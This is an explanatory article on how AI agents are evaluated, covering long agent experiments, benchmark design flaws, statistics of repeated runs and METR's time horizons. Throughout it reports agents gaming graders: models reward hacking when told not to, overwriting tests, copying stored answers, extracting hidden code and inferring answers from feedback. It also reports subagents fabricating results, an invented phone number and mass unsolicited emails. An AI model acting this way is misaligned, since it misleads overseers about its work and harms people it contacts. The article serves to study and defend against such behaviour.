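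Fable 5 could not take the test because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test it, along with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on a larger set of papers. Epoch AI has since run its own test, InnovationEval. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No" but calls the evidence early.

In CRUX, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented results in their final papers. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. Integrity problems were much more common in a larger study, *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems from Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports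 that 114 of 135 papers by nine agents had integrity defects and that no paper met all of the scientists' criteria. The instruction to check subagents' work may explain part of the difference, but the two CRUX papers are too few to establish that research agents are usually honest.

### A compiler and a village

Anthropic's C compiler experiment had a much more exact target. Nicholas Carlini had a team of Claude agents work on the compiler for about two weeks. Kapoor and colleagues report that the finished compiler passed 99% of a demanding standard test suite and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The programs it produced were less efficient than those from GCC, an established compiler, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Once the code had grown to around 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else.

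Enthusiasts saw this as months of expert engineering done in days, while critics compared the compiler with what a competent specialist would build. One complaint on the project's public page was that the compiler, as supplied, failed to compile "hello world", the first program in most textbooks. Kapoor and colleagues think much of the disagreement arose because the project never clearly stated what it was measuring. The result is impressive evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software people would want to use.

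The organisation AI Digest has run AI Village since April 2025. Several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity, organising an event or finding subscribers for a newsletter. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the agents often invented facts, repeated unproductive actions and struggled with graphical interfaces, but models from late 2025 did noticeably better.

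This improvement may not be entirely due to the models, because the goals changed from one experiment to the next and agents that share a chat can help or mislead one another. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that the web accumulates information agents can use, so in any evaluation on the open internet, even an identical task is a different test a year later. The village is better for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for than for measuring progress.

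### Is a single run just an anecdote?

Critics can object that a single run without a control group is an anecdote. The agent may have been lucky, nobody can repeat the run exactly, and the people who chose the task also decided how to interpret it. Kapoor and colleagues accept most of this, but reply that they want to show what is possible rather than what is typical. One success is enough to refute the claim that no agent can publish an app, and Apple needs to know that an agent can do so before such agents become common. They concede that one success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed, which takes further runs to estimate.

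This reply works for the app but not for the research papers. A success proves that something can be done, but a failure may only mean that the agent had the wrong prompt or an unlucky start, so the negative result needs more support. Some comes from the fact that the same weaknesses appeared in all five runs, counting two pilots and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the two graded agents did not run out of money. Still, the runs cover only two questions, and nobody gave a human researcher the same six days for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they treat the results as early evidence that frontier models "cannot solve weeks-long, open-ended AI research questions". The results show that two models available in mid-2026 failed on these questions in similar ways, and stronger models have appeared since.

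The positive claims are better supported. An agent built and published a simple app with little help, agents did days of machine learning engineering, and a team of agents built a working compiler. These results don't show how reliable the agents are, which model is best, or whether the products are good enough to depend on.

### Six recommendations

Kapoor and colleagues draw six recommendations from the app study and ten earlier evaluations. Each recommendation responds to something that went wrong or nearly did.

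1. State which ability the evaluation measures and what a success would imply. The dispute over the C compiler shows what happens otherwise.

2. Allow people to help with incidental obstacles, but record when, how and why they did. In one earlier experiment, two agents tried to train a neural network to behave like a general-purpose computer. Both cheated when they worked alone, and one of them succeeded with human guidance. A report that left out the guidance would have given the agent far too much credit.

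3. Analyse the logs and publish them. The app's approval gave no hint of the invented phone number. A log can also run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so outside readers may find things that the evaluators missed.

4. Monitor the agent during the run, for example with a second agent that flags unusual actions. In AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, and reading about that afterwards is too late for the recipients. A monitor might also have caught the phone number before the agent submitted it to Apple.

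5. Hold dry runs first. Two rehearsals of the app task revealed several faults in the scaffold, and the team stopped both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Rehearsals only help if they resemble the real run. The research study's two pilots had the model's reasoning switched off, which may be why the team discovered only later that OpenClaw mishandled the reasoning of Anthropic's models.

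6. Report the cost along with the result. Spending in the earlier evaluations ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to difficulty, and some teams did not disclose it at all. A single total can mislead as well. Someone who knew only that the app had cost $1,000 would overestimate the price of building and submitting another one by a factor of 40.

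## How do agents score well without doing the task, and what prevents it?

In CRUX #1, Apple's form accepted an invented phone number. Agents can similarly pass a benchmark's automated grading without doing the intended task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, a term from reinforcement learning, where "reward" means the score for an attempt. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that an agent receives no reward during a test. If it games the test anyway, it probably learned to do so on similar tasks in training.

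An agent can score well without doing the task if the grader accepts wrong work, the task has a shortcut, or the agent can influence its own grading. Each of these kinds of design error needs a different fix.

### Three design errors

KernelBench's grader can accept incorrect work. Agents in this benchmark write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and the grader compares each kernel's output with that of a correct program on random inputs. The inputs varied in their values but not in their shape or memory layout, so a kernel that failed on every other shape could pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels from an earlier study and found that the benchmark overestimated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. An agent can unintentionally get a higher score from this error by writing a kernel with a fault that the tests miss.

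A shortcut lets an agent reach an acceptable result without the ability under test. In τ-bench, for example, an agent can pass the impossible requests by returning nothing. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that always returns nothing scores 38%, more than the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o. An agent can also copy answers that the designers left within reach. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project history stored in the test environment. If it could not have solved any of those tasks itself, its score should have been about 61%. Stricter tests would not have caught the copying, because the copied repairs do fix the bugs.

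SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, let agents overwrite the tests used to grade their work. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could therefore score 100% without completing a single job. Even excellent tests would not prevent this, because the agent could replace them.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues compiled such errors into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers used or that had won awards at academic conferences, as well as on earlier reports of faults, established practice in software testing, and their own experience building benchmarks.

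The part on task validity covers the tools, the environment and the setup of each task. Its checks include whether the harness clears away everything left from the previous task, whether the agent is cut off from the answers, and whether an automatic solver can complete each task, which would prove the task is possible. The checks in the part on outcome validity depend on the grading method. A grader that searches for a phrase should account for the word "not" in front of it, and should not reward an agent for listing every possible answer. A grader that compares databases should accept every valid final state. If a language model is the judge, the designers should show how often it agrees with people.

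The third part covers reporting. Designers can't always remove a flaw, so the checklist includes disclosing it, estimating its effect on scores, and comparing agents with simple baselines.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

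| Benchmark | Design error | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as a correct refusal | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% with no job done |
| KernelBench | Test inputs always have the same shape | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignores wrong additions and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
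| OSWorld (using a desktop computer), browser tasks | Websites changed after release | Up to 28 points too low |

These effects aren't directly comparable. KernelBench's 31 points come from kernels that agents had actually written, while the 38% on τ-bench is the score of an agent with no ability at all. Subtracting 38 points from a published τ-bench score would be wrong, because an agent that reads the airline's policy and refuses for the right reason deserves its marks on the same tasks. The OSWorld figure also looks like a maximum. Thirteen of the 46 browser tasks (28%) had broken, so a score could be 28 points too low only if the agent would have solved all 13.

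Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites through known security flaws. For one kind of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in the database's log but did not check that the database had executed it. This error had inflated the success rate by 32.5 points. For another, agents were supposed to make the website contact a server, but they could contact it directly themselves. Blocking this lowered their success rate by 10 points. Zhu and colleagues report that the repairs reduced overestimation by 33 points overall, so most of the reduction seems to come from fixing the log check. The repaired benchmark was released as *CVE-Bench v2.0*.

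The checklist gives one point for each item a benchmark satisfies. This makes it easy to use, but the score doesn't reflect how serious each fault is. A benchmark could satisfy all but one item and still let an agent score 100% without doing anything.

### A program that solves nothing

In April 2026, researchers at Berkeley's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence built a program that exploits such faults in the grading and ran it on eight well-known benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the program solved none of the tasks but scored at or near 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld.

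Wang and colleagues, from the same team, followed this with BenchJack, a coding agent that audits benchmarks automatically. It identifies the places where the grader handles anything controlled by the agent being tested, searches them for faults, and writes a program to exploit them. That program has to start the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to an ordinary agent. Without these conditions, the audit would show only that someone who runs a benchmark can falsify its results, which is true of any benchmark.

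BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, which partly overlap with the eight tested in April, and scored close to 100% on nine of them. It scored above 90% on OSWorld, compared with 73% for the April program, so the earlier program had not reached the highest score the benchmark allowed.

The most damaging errors were running the grader in the agent's environment and relying on output the agent can alter. SWE-bench, for example, runs its tests in the same container as the agent's code and scores the agent on the results reported there, which the submitted code can change. The number of flaws is a poor measure of the danger, because most of the 219 affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can raise a score from 0 to 100%.

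### What models do without being told to cheat

The Berkeley team designed its programs to cheat, so the programs' scores show what the graders would accept, but not that any published score is false. To find out whether one is, evaluators have to look at what models do when simply given a task.

In 2025, METR measured how often OpenAI's o3 engaged in reward hacking. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, which has harder tasks from AI research, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies over 30% of runs, and on one task it occurred in every run. METR thinks the main reason may be that agents on RE-Bench could read the whole scoring code, which made it easier to get around and may also have given them the idea. But the tasks and the scaffold also differed. Wang and colleagues cite METR for a rate of over 30% but don't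 mention the much lower rate on HCAST.

Asking o3 not to cheat had little effect. METR added different instructions to one RE-Bench task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often the model began with a plan to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that the rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with an instruction to use only methods that the designer probably intended. A ten-point difference is only two runs, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating. The model also seemed to recognise what it was doing. When METR asked it ten times whether one such plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

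METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had done its tasks, even though they were paid for high scores. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

By 2026, cheating could make a measurement almost meaningless. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

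| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can make the estimate too low. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding such runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why the interval is very wide. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

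Other evidence from 2026 suggests that difficult tasks bring out this behaviour. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks. Rogero also cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets agents hacking tasks with rules about which systems they may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some runs, for example by looking for published solutions or by probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI counted any attempt to act outside the rules, even if the action could not affect the score, and most attempts may have failed. More capable models were not consistently more or less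 likely to cheat, and AISI suspects that how a developer trains a model matters more than how capable it is. Rogero finds that studies disagree on whether stronger models cheat more.

### What long runs add

The longer a run lasts, the more an agent can learn about the grader as well as the task. A ByteDance team found several examples of this while building and stress-testing the day-long tasks in *EdgeBench*. The team revised or dropped the affected tasks before the official tests, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

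In one task, the agent had to predict how a fluid flows behind a cylinder. After each submission, the grader reported the size of the error on every test case. If a guess of 10 has an error of 3, the hidden answer must be 7 or 13, and another guess shows which. Over more than 400 submissions, the agent worked out the hidden answers and put them in a lookup table. The table scored 1.000 despite being useless for predicting new cases, while the best physics-based model the team observed scored 0.165.

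An agent can also score well by fitting its solution to a fixed random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a simulation. In a task to teach a simulated two-legged robot to walk, the grader at first tested a single episode and used the same seed every time. One run's controller scored 301.5 on that episode but averaged about 12 over 100 episodes in the agent's own environment, because it had been fitted to one course and could barely walk on others.

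Changing the seed each time creates a different problem if the agent can submit often and keep its best score. On the video game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed seed from its own program after recognising that more varied results made a lucky score more likely. Its best score in 311 submissions was 1,501, while its average was 484. If a result has probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

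1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A result that has a 1% chance of occurring in each attempt has a 96% chance of occurring at least once in 311 attempts. The best score can therefore keep rising with more attempts even if the agent doesn't play any better.

The ByteDance team compared continuous runs with fresh starts, which shows how much of a rising score is luck. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 in one 12-hour run, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour runs. This check roughly doubles the cost of the evaluation.

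Visible tests can mislead in a long programming task even when the agent never sees the hidden answers. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 tasks, from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of each separate feature as often as they liked. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and grouping separately, while a hidden test asks for both at once. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap

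Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, a level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. Extra rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap.

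Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent did produce a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the answers to the visible tests. But an agent that honestly builds two features and fails to connect them also has a gap. Weaker models may have had larger gaps in this study because they write more bugs. Whether the gap comes from cheating or bugs, a developer who sees only the visible tests will overestimate how well the program works.

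### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is to run an agent that does nothing. Designers can also try one that always gives the same answer or one that lists every possible answer. These baselines take little effort to run and would have exposed τ-bench's 38% before release. They detect only crude shortcuts, though, and a shortcut can be harder to remove than to find. If τ-bench's designers dropped the impossible requests, the benchmark would no longer test whether an agent refuses them. They could instead require the agent to look up the booking and explain the rule, but then a correct refusal in unexpected words might fail.

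Making a grader stricter often makes it reject more acceptable work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of cases the grader had rejected acceptable work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. If an agent fails 60% of a benchmark's tasks and the 10.7% rate applies, wrongful rejections lower its score by 6.4 points. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not estimate how often graders pass bad work. WebArena's grader makes both errors. It had wrongly rejected five of the 23 failed WebArena runs in the audit, and Zhu and colleagues found that it accepts enough bad answers to inflate scores by up to 5.2 points. Making it stricter or more lenient would reduce one error and increase the other.

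An isolated grader protects against agents that tamper with their own grading. In *EdgeBench*, the agent works in an environment that contains no hidden tests. When it submits, the harness copies its work into a separate, temporary environment, runs the hidden tests there, returns the permitted feedback and deletes that environment. Designers have to build and maintain both environments for every task, and the agent gets its feedback more slowly.

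Isolating the grader from the agent doesn't prevent all cheating. The grader may still have to run the agent's code, and Wang and colleagues warn that this code can interfere with a grader even on a separate server. In one *EdgeBench* example, the grader was isolated, but its checks against cheating skipped a folder that the designers trusted, and the agent moved forbidden code into it. The agent's program scored 0.980, while the best run that followed the intended method scored 0.121. For tasks on a desktop computer, the grader has to inspect the machine that the agent used, so it can't exclude everything the agent has touched.

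Hidden tests and seeds make it harder to fit a solution to the grader. Hidden tests are fair only if they check what the instructions ask for, and failure to do this was the main trouble with SWE-bench's tests. Zhao and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each task that passes both the visible and the hidden tests, to show that the two are compatible. That takes a lot of work when a solution can run to 110,000 lines. Using many seeds takes more computing time, about 100 times as much for a grader that tests 100 episodes instead of one. Outsiders also can't check hidden tests for mistakes.

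Even hidden answers leak out through feedback, and the amount has a simple upper limit. If the grader can give m different replies to a submission, then after n submissions the agent has learned at most

n × log₂ m

bits about the answers, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A grader that replies only "pass" or "fail" reveals at most 400 bits in 400 submissions. One that reports the error on each of 100 test cases to six digits can reveal about 2,000 bits in a single submission. Giving less detailed feedback can therefore do more than limiting the number of submissions. The ByteDance team did both, and it also made agents wait between submissions.

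These limits make honest work harder too. In an *EdgeBench* task on gravitational waves, an agent raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100 by repeatedly testing changes to its analysis. It made 224 submissions, only 27 of which improved the best score by at least 0.1 points. A limit of 20 would have prevented most of this progress. Evaluators also could not detect cheating from the number of submissions alone, since this honest agent made more than half as many as the one that built the lookup table. A test of learning from feedback has to provide some feedback, which limits how much designers can restrict it. Evaluators can reserve a final set of cases on which the agent never receives feedback, but they then have to produce more test material.

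Adversarial audits check a benchmark for all kinds of faults before its release. Wang and colleagues provide a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for people to work through, ending with trial attacks. People must repeat this work for every benchmark and every revision, so Wang and colleagues also tested an automated version in which BenchJack attacks a benchmark, a coding agent repairs it, and BenchJack attacks it again.

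One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks. But when BenchJack searched for new ones, its success fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Three rounds reduced the share of tasks it could exploit to below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, though a stronger attacker might still find exploits there. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the single round. Wang and colleagues conclude that small repairs cannot fix a design in which the agent and the grader share an environment, and that such benchmarks need to be rebuilt.

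## How far can a result from a few expensive runs be trusted and repeated?

Even with a sound grader, one run can mislead, because the same agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, includes an expense-claim task that several models attempted three times. A Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 in its first two runs and 0.70 in its third. An evaluator who ran each model only once could have ranked either one far ahead.

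### What a few successes or failures can show

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of success in every run of a task, and no run affects another. The two measures that Kelly and colleagues used for their easy questions then depend only on p and the number of runs:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a probability p = 0.8 of succeeding on each of k = 5 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99.9%, while the chance of five successes is only 33%. The first figure applies when a programmer can test five proposed repairs and keep one that works, and the second applies when an airline's agent has to get five similar requests right.

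These formulas hold for a single task but not for an average over many tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times at each of two settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per try. If every task had a 34.4% chance of being solved, the formulas would give a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. Evaluators therefore have to calculate both measures for each task and then average the results.

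Evaluators have to infer p, the agent's true success rate, from the runs. An exact 95% confidence interval contains the values of p that fit the observed result, with at most a 2.5% risk of error at each end. For five successes in five runs, the lower end is where p^5 = 0.025, which gives p = 0.478. An agent that succeeds 48% of the time would succeed in all five runs in about one of every 40 such sets.

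| Successes | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |

The app that CRUX #1 got into the App Store belongs in the first row. It proves that success is possible but is consistent with almost any success rate.

If an agent never succeeds in n runs, the upper limit is the value of p at which such a streak of failures has a 5% chance:

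(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in this shortcut comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The shortcut overstates the limit for very small samples (for five runs, it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%), but for 30 runs it gives 10%, close to the exact 9.5%. The same rule applies to harmful actions. An agent that never deletes a customer's data in 30 runs might still do so in almost one run out of ten. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 runs, which would cost $300,000 at the price of CRUX #1.

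All these limits assume independent runs. If a bug in the scaffold or an outage at the model's provider spoils five runs at once, the five failures amount to one piece of evidence, and the interval is too narrow.

### How many runs it takes to rank agents

A benchmark with hundreds of tasks averages out only some of this luck. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, an unchanged agent's best and worst scores over ten runs of SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Improvements of 2 to 3 points, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls common in comparisons of such systems, could therefore be due to chance.

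The variation remained when the researchers set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next word, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely one. But small rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how a server groups its requests, can still change the choice when two words are almost equally likely. In two such runs on a Django bug, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed in a few harmless words. The run that then searched a single file put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the run that searched a whole folder succeeded.

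If σ is the standard deviation between passes and δ is the true difference between two agents, each agent needs about

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

passes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% level. The median σ in the experiment was 1.5 points, so a 2-point difference takes 9 passes per agent and a 1-point difference takes 36. More passes only establish how well an agent does on these 500 tasks, though. If the tasks are meant to represent bug reports in general, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of up to about 2 points, and repeating the same tasks does not reduce it.

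An evaluation with only one long task cannot average scores across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran one such task 52 times with each of six agents (three scaffolds, each with two models). The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late, and it has 40 experiments to improve the program. The score is the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees.

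Runs of the same agent typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst agents were 0.0095 apart. With three runs each, the weaker of two agents came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that separating the agents would take 39 to 113 runs of each. They also found that a larger model was better by 0.0091 on average, or 7.1 standard errors, yet a buyer who ran each model once would still have seen the smaller one do better 28% of the time.

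A Vending-Bench 2 score is a model's average balance over five runs, each simulating one year, according to Epoch AI. If both models' balances have a standard deviation of s, the difference between their averages has a standard error of s√(2/5), or 0.63s. With so few runs, the difference must be about 2.3 standard errors, or 1.46s, to be significant. Gemini 4 Carbon's average is $969 above GPT-6 Astra's, which is significant only if s is below about $660. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of $6,856 over Claude Fable 5.2 would be significant with s as high as about $4,700.

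Five runs per model can also distinguish two models without any assumption about the standard deviation. If all five of one model's balances are higher than all five of another's, luck is an unlikely explanation, since two equally good models would split this cleanly only 0.8% of the time. Readers can check this only if the leaderboard lists the balance from each run. Comparing many models calls for more caution. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and if all twelve were equally good, testing every pair at the 95% level would still give about three false positives on average. Five runs can also easily miss a rare disaster. An agent that goes bankrupt in one run in ten has a 59% chance of getting through all five.

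Choosing which runs to count can distort a result more than having few runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against picking the best run after seeing the results. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For the flight task that is 0.012, more than the gap between the best and worst agents. Leaving out unfinished runs is a less obvious form of selection. An agent that crashes on difficult data would look better because those runs wouldn't count. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) points out that a ranking of completed runs can depend on which runs complete, and recommends reporting completion rates along with scores and intervals.

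### How METR pools many tasks into a time horizon

METR gets more information from a few runs per task by combining tasks of very different lengths into one measure, the time horizon. It describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and code can grade all of them. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the same tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would.

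Each model attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success p to the human time t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The numbers α and β are chosen to fit that model's results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses p = 0.5, which is 2^(α/β). To see what this means, take a slope at which doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. If h is the time horizon, the equation then reduces to

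p = h / (h + t)

A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed 67% of the time on one-hour tasks, 33% on four-hour tasks and 11% on 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon can also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

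The estimate becomes unreliable when a model can do most of the tasks. Suppose the simplified curve holds and METR has only ten tasks at the difficult end, each 16 hours long. A model that solves six of them has an estimated horizon of 24 hours. Solving seven raises the estimate to 37 hours, eight to 64, and nine to 144. Horizons have doubled about every six and a half months, so one lucky or broken task can change the result as much as four to eight months of ordinary progress. The real fit also uses the shorter tasks, but if the model solves nearly all of them, they add little information about where the curve crosses 50%.

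For this reason, METR (2026) added long tasks to its set in January 2026, which grew from 170 to 228 tasks, with the number that take at least eight hours rising from 14 to 31. The larger set soon had too few long tasks as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, partly because the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it began to warn that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. The later estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

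In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says some abilities are still improving exponentially but models are weaker at work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

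METR lists several limits that more tasks of the same kind would not remove. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who knows the project would often be faster. The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and no colleagues to consult, and agents do worse on messier tasks. METR also does not report the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. That would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

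### How much of the time horizon depends on the analysis?

METR publishes its data, so other people can test how much the results depend on its choices. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) notes that METR treats the human times as exact, although they typically rest on about four attempts. Allowing for this uncertainty widens the intervals for the time horizons by 14%. METR also leaves out failed human attempts. Including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, since people who give up on a task would have needed longer than those who finish. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

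The doubling time is much more reliable, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change it. It moved by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. When METR changed its task set, its estimate for the whole period only went from 195.8 to 196.5 days. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would also distort the trend. This could happen if METR tended to hire stronger people for harder tasks, which would make the human times on those tasks too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

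Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the straight-line relation between human time and difficulty in METR's equation. They let the line bend, and their version predicts held-out results better than METR's does. They find that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal gains in ability.

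Statistical choices also matter more as the tasks become too easy for the models. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The broad trend can therefore be trusted, but a difference between 12 hours for one model and 10 for another means little.

### Why a score needs a cost

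METR checks whether a model had enough tokens to finish its runs, because the score of an agent cut off too early mostly reflects the token limit. A larger budget often lets an agent solve more tasks, and the simplest way to use it is to allow retries. One agent solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on a single try and 52.9% at least once in five tries, at roughly five times the cost.

This gain is only useful if somebody can recognise the successful attempt. In the flight task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka threw out runs that had broken the rules on data and kept whichever of three runs scored best on a separate set of flights. The result beat a single run by 0.0081, almost as much as the gain from switching to the larger model. The rule check was essential because the runs that broke the rules, though only 10 of 312, included the seven highest scores.

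Extra spending doesn't always help. In the tests for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which used models from 2025, raising reasoning effort lowered accuracy more often than not. Models may also differ in how much they gain from extra spending. METR offered this hypothesis in December to explain why two kinds of measurement disagree about recent progress, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If the hypothesis is right, a model that beats another on a small budget may lose to it on a large one, and a single score can't show at what budget the ranking changes.

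A leaderboard can plot success against cost and mark the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on both. On one data analysis benchmark, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. The better choice depends on how much the extra three percentage points are worth to the buyer.

The price of a run is also a poor guide if failures cause extra work. If a run costs c, succeeds with probability p, and each failure costs d to find and undo, the average cost of one success is

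(c + (1 − p)d) / p

Here are two invented agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40% | 80% |
| Cost per run | $2 | $10 |
| Cost per success if failures are free | $5.00 | $12.50 |
| Cost per success if each failure costs $20 | $35.00 | $17.50 |

Agent A is the better choice for a programmer with a fast and reliable test suite, and agent B for a company where an employee has to repair the damage. The formula assumes that a retry has the same chance of succeeding as the first attempt, so it is too optimistic for tasks that an agent can never do.

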